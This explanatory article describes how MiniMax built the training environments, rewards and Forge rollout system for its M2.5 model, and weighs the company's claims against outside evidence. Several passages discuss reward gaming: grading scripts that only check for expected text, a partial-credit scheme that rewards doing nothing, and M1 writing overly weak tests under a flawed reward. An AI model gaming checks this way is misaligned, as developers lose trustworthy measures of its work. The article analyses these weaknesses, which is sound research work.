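# How MiniMax trained M2.5 with reinforcement learning across real-world environments

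## What MiniMax released and what it claimed

MiniMax-M2.5 is a large language model from MiniMax, an AI company based in Shanghai. The company released it on 12 February 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7*, barely a month after its stock-market debut in Hong Kong. MiniMax built the model for multi-step work, such as repairing software, searching the web or preparing a spreadsheet. It attributed much of the model's skill to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and behaviour that scores well becomes more likely. This training needs many tasks that a computer can set up and score. Barber and Denain wrote in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI that such tasks have become central to how the leading laboratories train their models, citing a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year.

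MiniMax published M2.5's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. The licence is permissive and asks for attribution in commercial use, according to *MiniMax M2.5* (2026) by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The European Open Source AI Index's *Minimax-M2.5* entry lists no sources for the training data. Outsiders can therefore measure what M2.5 does but cannot rerun its training.

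The model has about 230 billion parameters, or weights, and uses about 10 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), MiniMax's technical report on the model family, each layer has 256 experts and uses eight at a time. The model therefore needs the storage of a large network but roughly the computation of a small one.

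M2.5 followed M2, released in late October 2025, and M2.1. The researcher and blogger mlabonne observed that M2.5 has the same architecture as M2. MiniMax's current flagship is M4, a 2.74-trillion-parameter model released in December 2026, which MiniMax still trains with the learning rule it used for M2.5.

### An agent fixing a bug

SymPy is a Python library for algebra. A user reported that its kernS function crashed on the formula (2\*x)/(x-1) because the code used a variable named kern before assigning it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives this as an example of a well-described bug, and it is also useful for explaining the vocabulary.

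A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time. It cannot open a file, so it cannot repair SymPy on its own. Developers therefore run it inside a program called a harness ("scaffold" in MiniMax's papers), which acts on what the model writes. The harness sends the model the bug report and a list of tools, which might include a file search, an editor and a command line. The model replies with a few lines of reasoning and a request to search the code for kernS. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Through further requests, the model opens the file, runs kernS on the failing formula, changes a line and runs the formula again, until it reports that the job is done. A model working in such a loop is called an agent.

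All this text has to fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can process at once. M2.5's window is 196,608 tokens, which is plenty for fixing a small bug. Reading many web pages can exceed it, and then the harness has to drop, shorten or summarize older text, which is called context management.

The choice of harness can greatly affect a model's score, so scores from two different harnesses are not a valid comparison of two models. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of software problems with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of an agent as a test of the harness and the model working together.

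### How training changes the model

An environment packages a task so that a computer can assign and grade it. For the SymPy bug, it would contain the bug report, a copy of the library from before the fix with everything needed to run it, the tools the agent can use, and a test that checks whether kernS returns the right expression for (2\*x)/(x-1). Each attempt produces a trajectory, the full record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase. In the simplest case, it is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

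*The MiniMax-M2 Series* formalizes this. At step $t$, the model receives a state $s_t$, the current contents of the context window, and produces an action $a_t$, a complete reply including its reasoning and any tool request. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the model, with weights $\theta$, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. A trajectory is the sequence $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T, a_T)$, and training changes $\theta$ so that trajectories with a high reward become more probable. In these equations, "environment" covers everything outside the model, including the harness, whereas in MiniMax's announcements it mostly means a task with its workspace.

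The M2 models went through three stages of training. In pre-training, the network learned to predict the next token on 29.2 trillion tokens of text and code. Then, in supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate selected trajectories. For example, a model shown the record of an agent that successfully repaired a bug like the one in kernS learns to produce the same steps at the same points.

In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model makes several attempts of its own at the bug instead of copying a record. One attempt might give kern a value at the right place, while another might stop the crash but return the wrong expression. The tests score both, and the weight update makes the actions in the better attempt more probable and those in the worse one less probable. Nobody has to write out the correct steps in advance, as long as a program can check whether the result is good.

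The order of these stages makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning achieved. A model can learn planning or brevity by imitating trajectories that have those qualities. For search and office tasks, MiniMax took example trajectories from "a rotating set of strong teacher models", a practice known as distillation. So when M2.5 does something that an earlier model did not, the cause may be mostly the examples it imitated rather than the rewards.

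### What SWE-bench Verified tests

MiniMax reported a score of 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems like the kernS bug. Each problem comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code without seeing the tests that will check it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others already pass on the old code and check that the edit hasn't broken anything else. A problem counts as solved only if every test passes, and the score is the share of problems solved.

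OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 with the creators of the original SWE-bench, because many of the original problems were vague or had unfair tests. It had 93 developers review 1,699 of those problems, with three developers on each, and ruled out 68.3% based on their objections. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than fifteen minutes for 196 of the set's 500 repairs, and more than an hour for only 45. A good score therefore shows skill at small, contained repairs but is weak evidence that a model can plan a large project.

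Eleven days after M2.5's release, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that engineers re-examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently and found material faults in 59.4% of them, often tests that reject correct repairs. OpenAI also probed three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that all three could reproduce the published repair or exact details of the problem text for certain tasks, so some of the answers were evidently in their training data. OpenAI did not probe M2.5, but the projects used in the test are public and MiniMax builds many of its own coding tasks from public GitHub repositories, so there is no obvious reason to think its models avoided the problem.

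### Four claims about training

In its release post MiniMax has a good deal to say about price and office work as well. The claims that concern the training method come to four:

1. Training covered "hundreds of thousands of complex real-world environments". More than 200,000 of them were for coding, in over ten programming languages. MiniMax adds that it has turned most of the tasks and workspaces within the company into environments.
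2. The training made the model reason efficiently. As support, MiniMax reports that M2.5 finishes SWE-bench Verified tasks sooner than M2.1 and needs fewer rounds of search on web research.
3. The training made the model decompose tasks well. MiniMax describes a "Spec-writing tendency" that emerged during training: before writing any code, the model sets out the features, structure and interface of the project, as a software architect might.
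4. Reinforcement learning on this scale drove the rise in scores across the M2 series. MiniMax's own wording is milder, since it calls the scaling of reinforcement learning "one of the key drivers".

Nobody outside MiniMax can count the environments, but anyone can time M2.5 on a set of tasks or check whether it plans before it codes. The claims that use "made" and "drove" are harder to check because they are about causes. MiniMax names three things that determine how long a task takes: how well the model breaks it down, how many tokens it uses, and how fast the servers produce those tokens. M2.5 could therefore finish sooner than M2.1 because of faster servers, without any change in how the model reasons.

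MiniMax writes that it trained M2.5 to decompose tasks "optimally". No measurement in the post could establish that, because nobody has worked out how to decompose a software project optimally. One can test the weaker claim that the training made M2.5 better at breaking tasks down than its predecessors were.

### MiniMax's documents and the other evidence

MiniMax described the training in three documents. The release post contains the claims, the headline scores and a short outline of the method. The download page for the weights repeats that text and adds a table of further benchmark results.

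A day later, MiniMax published *Forge* (2026), a post about the training system of the same name. *Forge* explains how the system connects one model to many different harnesses and keeps the hardware busy when some attempts take seconds and others take hours. It also describes the rule that updates the policy, CISPO (Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization), and two rewards besides task success, one for behaviour at intermediate steps and one for finishing quickly. It gives a lower count of distinct scaffolds and environments than the release post, "over a hundred thousand" rather than hundreds of thousands.

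The technical report, from May 2026, is the most detailed of the three. It describes how MiniMax built the tasks and their graders and what went into supervised fine-tuning, and it gives the equations for the rewards and the update. But it covers the whole series up to M2.7, released in March 2026, and often doesn't specify which model a given batch of data was used for. Some of the data came too late for M2.5, so the report's chapters on data can't be read as a description of how that model was trained. For instance, MiniMax credits new data on complete software repositories for a 13-point gain from M2.5 to M2.7 on one of its internal tests.

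All of this comes from MiniMax, and there is no other source for the environments and rewards. The company's measurements can show that M2.5 differs from M2.1 under conditions it chose. Outside tests remove the bias that could come from the company's interest in the result. Artificial Analysis, for example, found that M2.5 used about 56 million output tokens on its set of tests, compared with about 58 million for M2.1, and judged the change immaterial. But no test of a finished model can identify which part of the training produced the result. Comparing successive models narrows the possibilities a little, because the architecture stayed the same from M2 to M2.5, though the training data and the rewards may both have changed between releases. Isolating a cause requires a controlled experiment that compares two copies of a model whose training differs in only one way. MiniMax has tested CISPO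 in controlled experiments, but on Qwen2.5-32B, as mlabonne reports, and the finding would still have to carry over to a much larger model doing much longer tasks. Observing M2.5 in ordinary use can reveal faults that no benchmark tests for and show whether a habit such as planning before coding persists with real users, but it can show very little about where the habit came from.

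## How the training environments were built and counted

MiniMax has described its coding environments in more detail than any other kind, first in two posts about M2.1, the model before M2.5. MiniMax's *M2.1* (2026), published on 4 January, explains why the company wanted tasks in many programming languages. On 22 January, MiniMax (2026) described the method step by step, and the May technical report covers the same steps. Since the January posts predate M2.5, that model's coding data very probably came from this pipeline or a larger version of it.

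### From pull request to running code

The pipeline starts from pull requests on GitHub, a website where developers share and maintain code. A pull request is a developer's proposal to change a project. A good one contains nearly everything an environment needs: a description of the problem, the changed code, and tests showing that the change works. MiniMax collects pull requests from public projects with permissive licences and keeps those that maintainers merged, or accepted, and that include relevant tests.

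MiniMax doesn't report how many pull requests it started with. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pipeline for Alibaba's Qwen models that began with about 33.3 million. Filtering them, mainly by size, the presence of tests and a link to a reported issue, left about one million.

The next step, which MiniMax calls the most critical, is to get the code running. A three-year-old version of a project may work only with particular versions of its language and libraries. The pipeline therefore gives each pull request a Docker container, an isolated package of files and software that behaves the same way on any machine. An agent writes a build script, runs it, reads the errors and revises the script until the project builds. For some languages and library versions the builds kept failing, so MiniMax had experts add their knowledge to the agent's procedure.

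Environments are easier to build for Python than for other languages. A Java project may depend on a specific version of the Java toolkit, a build tool and dozens of outside libraries, and MiniMax notes that an error in any of them can stop the build. Most Python projects use pytest to run their tests, while JavaScript projects use Jest, Mocha or Vitest, and the pipeline needs separate code to run each of these test programs and read its results.

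In an outside test, Chen and colleagues asked nine models, including M2.1, to turn 320 pull requests into environments. M2.1 succeeded on 54.7% of them overall, with 73% for Python and 22.5% for C and C++. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 77.8%, and a Qwen model trained for the task succeeded on 78.4%. To succeed, a model had to write a grading script that failed on the old code, passed on the repaired code and actually ran the program. Some scripts only searched the source files for text that the repair adds. Counting those as successes raises M2.1's figure to 61.9%, so roughly one in nine of its seemingly good scripts would have rewarded an agent for adding the expected text, whether or not the code worked.

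MiniMax's own success rate could be better or worse than this, because it depends heavily on the tools around the builder. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on another coding model, credits such tools with raising the share of successful builds from 16.5% to 57.2%. Whatever the rate, the projects that remain are the easy ones to build. In the Qwen collection, C and C++ supply under 5% of the environments and Python a quarter. MiniMax lists 13 languages for M2.5, including C, C++ and Rust, but doesn't give the share of each.

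### Turning tests into a reward

The pipeline labels each pull request by type, such as bug fix, new feature or performance improvement, and picks a reward to match.

For bug fixes, MiniMax uses the same two kinds of test as SWE-bench Verified: fail-to-pass tests, which should pass only after the repair, and pass-to-pass tests, which should pass both before and after it. MiniMax first runs the tests on the golden patch, the change the project's developers merged, and keeps the task only if the patch passes. The agent's repair can differ from the golden patch as long as it passes the tests.

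The strictest reward gives credit only when every test passes. If agents instead got partial credit for the share of tests passed, most of it would come from tests that already passed before they started, because pass-to-pass tests greatly outnumber fail-to-pass tests. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes about 100,000 Python tasks built from GitHub, with medians of 2 fail-to-pass tests and 68 pass-to-pass tests. On a task with those numbers, an agent that did nothing would pass 68 of 70 tests and get 97% of the credit. The Qwen pipeline uses a plain pass or fail. MiniMax writes that it can use "the test pass rate" as the reward, but doesn't specify whether this means the share of tests passed or the share of attempts that pass every test.

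New features need a different rule, because the tests often call functions that don't exist in the old code. MiniMax extracts the newly added tests and checks that the golden patch passes them. The agent has to give its functions the names the tests use, which it can know only if the description mentions them. Performance work has no bug to fix, so MiniMax looks for pass-to-pass tests that run measurably and reliably faster after the change.

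If a task's description leaves out something needed to pass the tests, the task can't be solved fairly. MiniMax has a language model compare the description with the tests and add the missing information. Zhao and colleagues point out that a description can also give away the solution, because developers often write it after the repair.

MiniMax has published no error rate for this check, so it is hard to know how many faulty tasks get through. OpenAI's human reviewers rejected most of the original SWE-bench problems they examined, and a language model is a less dependable reviewer. Chen and colleagues judged their tasks with a model that was 78.7% accurate against human labels, and they still found vague descriptions, containers that did not match the stated requirements, and tests that did not match the task. Faulty tests directly harm training, since the model learns to avoid correct repairs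 that fail them and becomes more likely to produce wrong repairs that pass.

### One pull request, five tasks

MiniMax also makes several tasks out of each pull request. Suppose a calendar library has a function, add_months, that crashes when a user adds one month to 31 January, because there is no 31 February. A developer submits a pull request that makes the function return the last day of February instead. The pull request includes two new tests, one for ordinary years and one for leap years. The library already had 60 tests, which still pass.

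The basic task is to fix the bug. The agent gets the old library and the description, and its repair must pass the 2 new tests and the 60 old ones.

The pipeline can make a harder version by injecting another bug. Suppose it changes the date reader to read 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April. Several of the 60 old tests then fail and become fail-to-pass tests, and the agent has two unrelated bugs to find.

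The pipeline can also merge neighbouring pull requests into one task. If the next pull request added a function, add_years, that relies on add_months, the combined task would be to fix add_months and write add_years, with the tests from both pull requests.

In a test-writing task, the agent has to write a test for the bug instead of repairing it. The test should fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. This check rules out tests that always pass or always fail, but not weak ones. For example, a test that only checks that add_months doesn't crash would earn the reward, but a repair that returned 1 January would also pass it. MiniMax reports a similar problem with an earlier model, M1, which wrote overly simple tests because of a badly designed reward. M1 used its own tests to choose among several candidate repairs, and as a result it chose many wrong ones.

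Finally, the pull request can become a code review task. The agent reads the proposed change and points out its defects, such as failing to handle leap years. No code has to run, so the task may not need a container. A second language model checks the answer, so MiniMax calls such tasks "approximately verifiable".

These five tasks train different skills, but they all involve the same small library, and four involve the same bug. They surely teach a model less than five unrelated pull requests would, which matters when counting them.

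### Applications built from scratch

Building a new application is harder to grade because there is no existing project and there are no tests. MiniMax's engineers, who know what real requests look like, write templates for invented ones, specifying things like the web framework, design constraints and a realistic use. A program fills in the templates with randomly chosen components and scenarios, and a language model expands each into several requests. Another model then rejects requests that are vague, infeasible or technically incoherent.

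To grade the result, a second agent installs the application and uses it. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* divides the inspection into three layers:

1. Execution: the software installs and builds, the server starts, and the page loads without errors. A failure here means immediate rejection.
2. Interaction: the agent clicks buttons and fills in forms using Playwright, a tool for operating a web browser from a program. It checks that the main features work from start to finish.
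3. Appearance: the agent assesses the layout, colours and general visual quality.

Each criterion gets a pass or a fail, with evidence, and the overall pass rate is the reward. On a site for booking tennis courts, for example, the agent could book a court and check whether the slot disappears from the calendar. A model that judged only a screenshot would not notice if the booking button did nothing. Judging appearance is still a matter of taste, and MiniMax writes that it focuses on standards that different raters tend to apply consistently.

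It would be a mistake to assume that all of this took place in reinforcement learning. The technical report presents the inspection mainly as a way to choose examples for supervised fine-tuning: the model builds many applications, and MiniMax keeps the good ones as material to imitate. The report calls this a foundation for the reinforcement learning that follows, without explaining how much of the same grading continues there. (While collecting the examples, MiniMax also gave the model expert instructions and later removed part of them, which bears on the claim about planning.)

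### Terminal tasks from Stack Overflow

In a terminal task, an agent types commands to do a job such as repairing a server's configuration. MiniMax takes the material for these tasks from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask and answer technical questions. It keeps threads that have an accepted answer and a decent score and describe a moderately difficult problem that could be reproduced on a Linux machine. A model rewrites each thread as a task with a definite starting state and criteria for success.

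For example, given a thread about deleting old log files without touching the ones still in use, an agent would write the instructions for a container full of suitable log files, plus a test script that checks which files remain. If the script doesn't work, the agent gets the error report and tries again, up to a limit. MiniMax then produces versions of the task with fewer hints. One version might name the folder and the command to use, while another only asks for the old logs to be deleted. All versions share one set of tests, so that the tests depend on the result and not on the task's wording. MiniMax prefers the versions that a reference model solves least often.

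Each Terminal-Gym task uses a problem that a real programmer once had, but the machine, its files and the tests are artificial. The reward still comes from a proper program check. It is uncertain whether any of these tasks were used to train M2.5. The pipeline appears in the technical report but in neither of the January posts.

### Search questions with obscured clues

MiniMax had a method for creating web search questions well before M2.5. *WebExplorer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between MiniMax and two universities, describes a way to produce questions that take many searches to answer. A model browses outwards from a Wikipedia topic and writes a question that connects several of the facts it found. It then makes the question harder over five rounds by removing clues or making them vaguer.

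One of their examples starts from Brazil's national football team. The model finds the deciding match of the 1950 World Cup, then the referee, who later became chairman of an English club, and then that club's victory in the 1976 FA Cup final. The question is which minute the winning goal was scored in, and the answer is the 83rd. The question's first version mentions that the club beat Manchester United and that the scorer died at 44, both of which are easy to search for. The final version leaves out the scorer's age at death and replaces Manchester United with "a First Division giant".

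MiniMax reports that making the clues in questions vaguer raised the average number of turns needed to answer them from 7.9 to 9.9, and that it used this method for M2.1. The figures come from *WebExplorer*, where Claude 4 Sonnet answered the questions, so they describe the questions and not any improvement in MiniMax's models. Claude's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 67.1%. Most of that drop is presumably because the questions were harder, but a vaguer clue can also leave a question with more than one defensible answer.

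The web pages are real, then, though hardly anyone would ask such a question except as a puzzle. For the small model that Liu and colleagues trained on them, the reward was

$$R = 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}},$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ covers correctly written tool requests and $R_{\text{correct}}$ depends on whether another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judges that the answer matches the known one. The technical report adds a condition for the M2 series. MiniMax accepts an example only if the answer rests on evidence that the agent retrieved, because a model might otherwise recite it from memory or make it up. Broader questions with no single short answer go to a judge model, which scores the resulting report for accuracy, openness about uncertainty and the like.

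The prompt for writing these questions included three question-and-answer pairs from BrowseComp, a search benchmark on which MiniMax later reported M2.5's score. The pairs served as a style guide, which is different from training on the test. But because the training questions imitate BrowseComp's peculiar style, a gain on BrowseComp may overstate the gain on ordinary searches.

### Office documents, spreadsheets and slides

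Office tasks are the hardest family to make both "real-world" and "verifiable". MiniMax writes in the release post that senior professionals in finance, law and the social sciences helped define the tasks and build the data for M2.5. In the technical report, it describes a more automated process for the whole series. MiniMax starts with GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office tasks, and keeps the tasks that its harness can run. It then generates many more by dividing lists of occupations by speciality and region, and writing a task and a folder of supporting documents for each.

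A judge model scores the results against a list of criteria, including whether they contain critical errors and whether they suit the region. A further pass removes attempts that invent data or references. The GDPval tasks apparently stay in the training collection alongside the synthetic ones. If this was already true for M2.5, its results on tests derived from GDPval partly reflect familiarity with the material.

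Financial questions allow a stricter check. *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds each question from tool results, whereas the usual method is to write a question first and then find out whether the available tools can answer it. An agent calls real tools, perhaps one that fetches a company's quarterly revenue and another that computes growth rates. A model then writes a question that the results answer, such as which quarter had the fastest growth. The question must be answerable because the agent already has the answer, and a program can compare later attempts with it. MiniMax calls this its own earlier work, but the paper dates from March 2026, the month after M2.5 came out.

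MiniMax builds spreadsheet tasks in a similar way. An agent performs a series of simple operations on a workbook, and a model works backwards from the outcome to a question. To grade an attempt, a program recalculates the formulas and compares the cells with the correct values. If several workbooks would be acceptable, MiniMax uses a judge instead.

For slides, MiniMax has models write new presentations from source documents and edit existing ones. It checks that the code runs, that an agent finds the slides functional, and that the layout follows some basic rules. A model then looks at the rendered pages. As with applications, the report describes most of these office checks as ways to decide which example attempts from teacher models to accept, not as rewards in reinforcement learning.

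### What MiniMax counted

MiniMax's figures from the first weeks of 2026 are hard to reconcile, though the release post gives the impression of one enormous collection of realistic tasks.

| Date | Model | What MiniMax counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | M2.1 | "environments" from GitHub | over 100,000 |
| 22 January | M2.1 | "runnable PRs" (pull requests) | over 10,000 |
| 22 January | M2.1 | "variable tasks" | over 140,000 |
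| 12 February | M2.5 | coding "environments" | over 200,000 |
| 12 February | not specified | environments made from company work | "hundreds of thousands" |
| 13 February | M2.5 | "scaffolds and environments" | over 100,000 |

("Variable" may be a slip for "verifiable".) None of the documents defines what counts as one environment. The technical report gives the amount of pre-training text to the nearest 0.1 trillion tokens but gives no sizes for the data used after pre-training.

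The two January posts concern the same model, and their figures agree much better if an environment is one task, like each of the five from the calendar library, rather than one pull request. According to the earlier post, each of the 100,000 environments has a complete issue, code and tests, which sounds like one pull request each. But the later post reports only a little over 10,000 runnable pull requests, which yielded about 14 tasks each on average.

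If MiniMax counted the same way for M2.5 and the ratio held, its 200,000 environments would come from about 14,000 pull requests. That is under 2% of the 807,693 environments in the Qwen collection, each of which comes from its own pull request. If MiniMax instead meant separate pull requests, the number grew about twentyfold between M2.1 and M2.5. The Qwen project shows that this is technically possible, but MiniMax would probably have mentioned it, so it seems more likely that the company was counting tasks.

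Counting containers would give yet another number. To save computation, Zhao and colleagues built containers for at most ten pull requests per project and reused them for other pull requests from around the same time, so they had considerably fewer containers than tasks. When MiniMax writes that it can run tens of thousands of environments at once, it must mean running copies, since a single task can have many copies running.

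The Forge post also counts harnesses. Its total covers "scaffolds and environments" together, and at one point MiniMax treats the two words as synonyms. MiniMax had integrated only hundreds of types of scaffold, so they can't account for much of a total above 100,000 unless each pairing of a scaffold with a task counts separately. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't fully explain why this total is lower than the release post's. Some of the 200,000 coding environments may have been used for it, and Forge handles only reinforcement learning, but the release post attributes "hundreds of thousands" to reinforcement learning specifically.

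MiniMax also says that it turned most of the company's own tasks and workspaces into environments, and that these number in the hundreds of thousands. Taken literally, this would be the most realistic material of all, because it would come from work that somebody needed done. But the technical report describes no pipeline for converting company work. Its coding tasks come from GitHub, Stack Overflow and engineers' templates, and its office tasks come largely from a benchmark and synthetic workplaces. MiniMax may have left this source undescribed, or the statement may refer loosely to every environment the company has built. In the documented pipelines, "real-world" means that some of the materials are real, such as the code, the web pages or the workbooks. Only the GitHub and Stack Overflow tasks are usually based on a problem that someone had.

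Another difficulty is that developers often build far more tasks than they use. A model learns little from tasks it always or never solves, so developers tend to drop both kinds before reinforcement learning. In *DIVE*, Chen and colleagues had the model try each of 38,000 available tasks eight times, and kept the 3,200 it solved between one and five times. Liu and colleagues made about 40,000 search questions and used roughly 12,000 in reinforcement learning. If MiniMax kept the same proportion as Chen and colleagues, 200,000 coding environments would shrink to about 17,000. MiniMax hasn't published how many remained, or how many attempts the model made at each.

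MiniMax writes that it has verified a positive correlation between model capability and both the number of environments and the number of training steps. It gives no figures, and a correlation with both can't show how much the environments contributed. The *DIVE* experiments suggest that variety matters more than quantity. On unfamiliar tasks, a small model did better with more varied training data than with more data of the same kind, even when the varied set was a quarter of the size. If that holds for a model as large as M2.5, the numbers of distinct projects and tools, neither of which MiniMax has published for M2.5, would be more informative than any of the totals in the table.

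## How the Forge system runs agents and collects their attempts

Forge runs large numbers of agents in the environments and turns their attempts into training data. These attempts last from seconds to hours and run in many different harnesses, but Forge still has to update the model in a steady direction.

MiniMax calls the conflict between throughput, stability and flexibility an "impossible triangle". Throughput is the number of tokens the system processes per second. Stability means successive updates don't push the weights in very different directions. Flexibility means developers can connect any agent without rewriting the training code. Throughput can conflict with stability, for example, because the easiest way to keep the hardware busy is to train on whichever attempts finish first. Those are mostly attempts at short, easy tasks, so the model trains on easy tasks first and hard ones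 later, which makes its updates erratic.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* expresses the aim as

$$\max_\theta J(\theta) = \text{Throughput}(\mathcal{A}) \times \text{SampleEfficiency}(\mathcal{A}),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the agent and sample efficiency is the average improvement from each training sample. This has to hold for any agent, and the variance of the updates has to stay below a limit. A system that doubles its speed but halves what the model learns from each sample has therefore gained nothing. MiniMax gives no values for sample efficiency or for the limit, so the formula explains the company's priorities but doesn't let anyone measure how well Forge meets them.

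### One request through Forge

Suppose an agent has to repair the add_months function in the calendar library. The agent runs in OpenCode, a coding harness that MiniMax used in training.

Forge has three parts. The agent side holds the harness and the container with the calendar library. The training and inference side holds the rollout engine, which runs the model to generate text, and the train engine, which changes the model's weights. A middle layer connects the two sides through a gateway server, which passes requests and replies between them, and a data pool, which stores the records.

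1. OpenCode puts its instructions, the bug report and a list of tools into a request and sends it to the gateway, in a standard format that many model services accept.
2. The gateway forwards the request to the rollout engine. The model replies with some reasoning and a request to search the code for add_months.
3. The gateway returns the reply to OpenCode, which runs the search in the container. The data pool receives a record of the exchange.
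4. OpenCode adds the search result to the conversation and sends a new, longer request. This continues until the agent reports that it has fixed the bug.
5. Forge runs the tests and calculates the reward. The train engine later takes the records from the data pool, updates the weights using the CISPO rule and passes the new weights to the rollout engine.

The rollout engine generates new attempts while the train engine processes old ones, and the data pool holds the attempts waiting to be processed. Connecting another agent takes little work. MiniMax wrote in January that, at the time of M2.1, a developer had to supply only four functions, which prepare the agent, run it, process its output and calculate the reward.

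Each request and its reply form one training sample. An attempt with 30 turns therefore produces 30 samples, although the reward depends on the attempt as a whole. MiniMax writes that Forge processed "millions of samples" a day. If each of those samples is one turn and an average attempt takes 50 turns, a million samples would come from 20,000 attempts.

MiniMax doesn't explain how Forge keeps track of tokens. A harness works with text, and the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. If a training system stores only the text and splits it again later, it may calculate probabilities for tokens that the model never produced. *LoongSage* (2026) describes a training system from the Chinese company Baidu in which a router records the exact tokens going into and out of the model. MiniMax objects that existing designs of this kind tie agents too closely to the model's internal workings.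 That objection doesn't apply to LoongSage, where the router does all the conversion between text and tokens and the harness handles only text.

### White-box and black-box agents

Forge treats an agent as a white box or a black box, depending on how much of its inner working it has access to.

For a white-box agent, the developer registers the context-management rule with Forge, and Forge applies it. If $o_t$ is the tool's result after the context $s_t$ and the reply $a_t$, the next context is

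$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{CM}}(\text{concat}(s_t, a_t, o_t)),$$

where "concat" joins the three pieces of text and $f_{\text{CM}}$ is the rule. The rule might keep the instructions and the last ten turns and drop the rest. Since Forge has the rule, it can reconstruct exactly what was in the model's context at any point.

With a black-box agent, Forge receives only the requests. If one request contains 90,000 tokens and the next only 12,000, the harness may have summarized the history or started a sub-agent, a second agent that handles part of the task in its own context. Forge can train on both requests without determining which happened, because each sample contains the full text that the model received.

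This matters because many users run M2.5 in harnesses that MiniMax doesn't control. In *QwenGyre*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a similar system at Alibaba for tasks that last hours and involve hundreds of steps. They point out that the most capable harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex, are closed and change quickly, so rebuilding one inside a training system would be impractical. The model would also train in a different harness from the one its users have.

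Black-box training also has drawbacks. The training system generally can't pause a black-box agent and resume it later. If the rollout engine is too busy to respond, the harness may time out, and the attempt fails for a reason unrelated to the model. Attempts with many sub-agents or summaries also split into more sequences, so they can have an outsized influence on the update. Wang and colleagues average within each attempt to prevent this.

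Sub-agents also make credit hard to assign. If one sub-agent finds the bug and another wastes an hour, the tests still give a single result for the whole attempt. *LoongSage* calls dividing credit among sub-agents an open research problem, and the system it describes leaves their replies out of training. MiniMax extracts the sub-agents' trajectories from its logs but doesn't describe how it divides credit among them.

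MiniMax reports consistent improvements even with black-box agents. Improvement is expected in the harnesses used for training, but it doesn't show that the skill carries over to others. As evidence that it does, MiniMax cites tests in two "out-of-distribution" harnesses, Droid and OpenCode, in its release post. But in the Forge post, it gives its OpenCode agent as an example of black-box training, so M2.5 was probably trained in OpenCode. If so, only the Droid result is evidence that the skill transfers.

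### Clearing the context during training

A long web search fills the context with old results and abandoned ideas. MiniMax found that earlier models lost track of important information even before the context window was full, a problem it calls "context rot". A harness for a search agent may therefore remove text long before then. When MiniMax tested M2.5 on BrowseComp, the harness deleted all earlier replies and tool results whenever the context passed 30% of its maximum length (about 59,000 tokens).

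This can cause problems if the model first encounters it after training. While working on the question about the 1976 FA Cup final, a model trained only on attempts with their full history might identify the referee of the 1950 match early on and rely on the name staying in its context. If the harness then replaces the history with a short summary that omits the name, the model might repeat the search or guess, because it never trained with such gaps. MiniMax calls this an "inference-training mismatch" and writes that it lowers performance.

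Forge avoids the mismatch by managing the context during training as well. If the harness shortens the history after turn 20, the sample for turn 21 contains the shortened version, and the model learns to continue from there. Training also affects what the model does before the history is shortened, because the reward depends on the whole attempt. If a clear note at turn 19 is kept in the summary and leads to the right answer, the update makes similar notes more likely.

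According to MiniMax, this teaches the model to anticipate cuts and retain what the task requires. How much it can retain depends on the harness. A summary can preserve a well-written note, but under the BrowseComp rule a cut removes all the model's replies, and it starts again with little more than the question. Training under that rule could still teach it to search efficiently from a fresh start or to answer before reaching the limit.

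MiniMax's documents differ on whether the model or the harness cuts the context. The Forge post calls context management "an explicit agent action", while the technical report mostly treats it as part of the environment and adds that the model doesn't need information about how its context was produced. Both probably occur, since the report also allows for model replies that request a change to the context.

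### Which finished attempts training may use

Attempts don't always finish in the order they entered the queue, so Forge needs a rule for which ones the train engine may use. Under strict first-in, first-out (FIFO) order, one slow attempt holds up all the finished ones behind it, leaving hardware idle. A greedy rule, which takes whatever finishes first, keeps the hardware busy, but the early updates then come mostly from short, easy tasks and the later ones from a cluster of hard tasks. MiniMax warns that this makes training unstable.

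Forge uses a compromise called windowed FIFO. The train engine may take any finished attempt inside a window that begins at the oldest unused attempt. Attempts beyond the window must wait, even if they have finished. The table shows a queue of ten attempts with a window of three. Attempts 1 and 4 are difficult repairs, and attempts 7 and 10 are still running at the end.

| Time | Newly finished | Window | Used for training | Finished but waiting |
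|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 1–3 | 2 | 5, 6, 8, 9 |
| 25 minutes | 3 | 1–3 | 3 | 5, 6, 8, 9 |
| 90 minutes | 1 | 1–3, then 4–6 | 1, 5, 6 | 8, 9 |
| 2 hours | 4 | 4–6, then 7–9 | 4, 8, 9 | none |

After 25 minutes, the train engine has used attempts 2 and 3, but the window can't move because attempt 1 is still running. Once attempt 1 finishes and the train engine uses it, the oldest unused attempt is number 4. The window moves to 4–6, which makes attempts 5 and 6 available at once.

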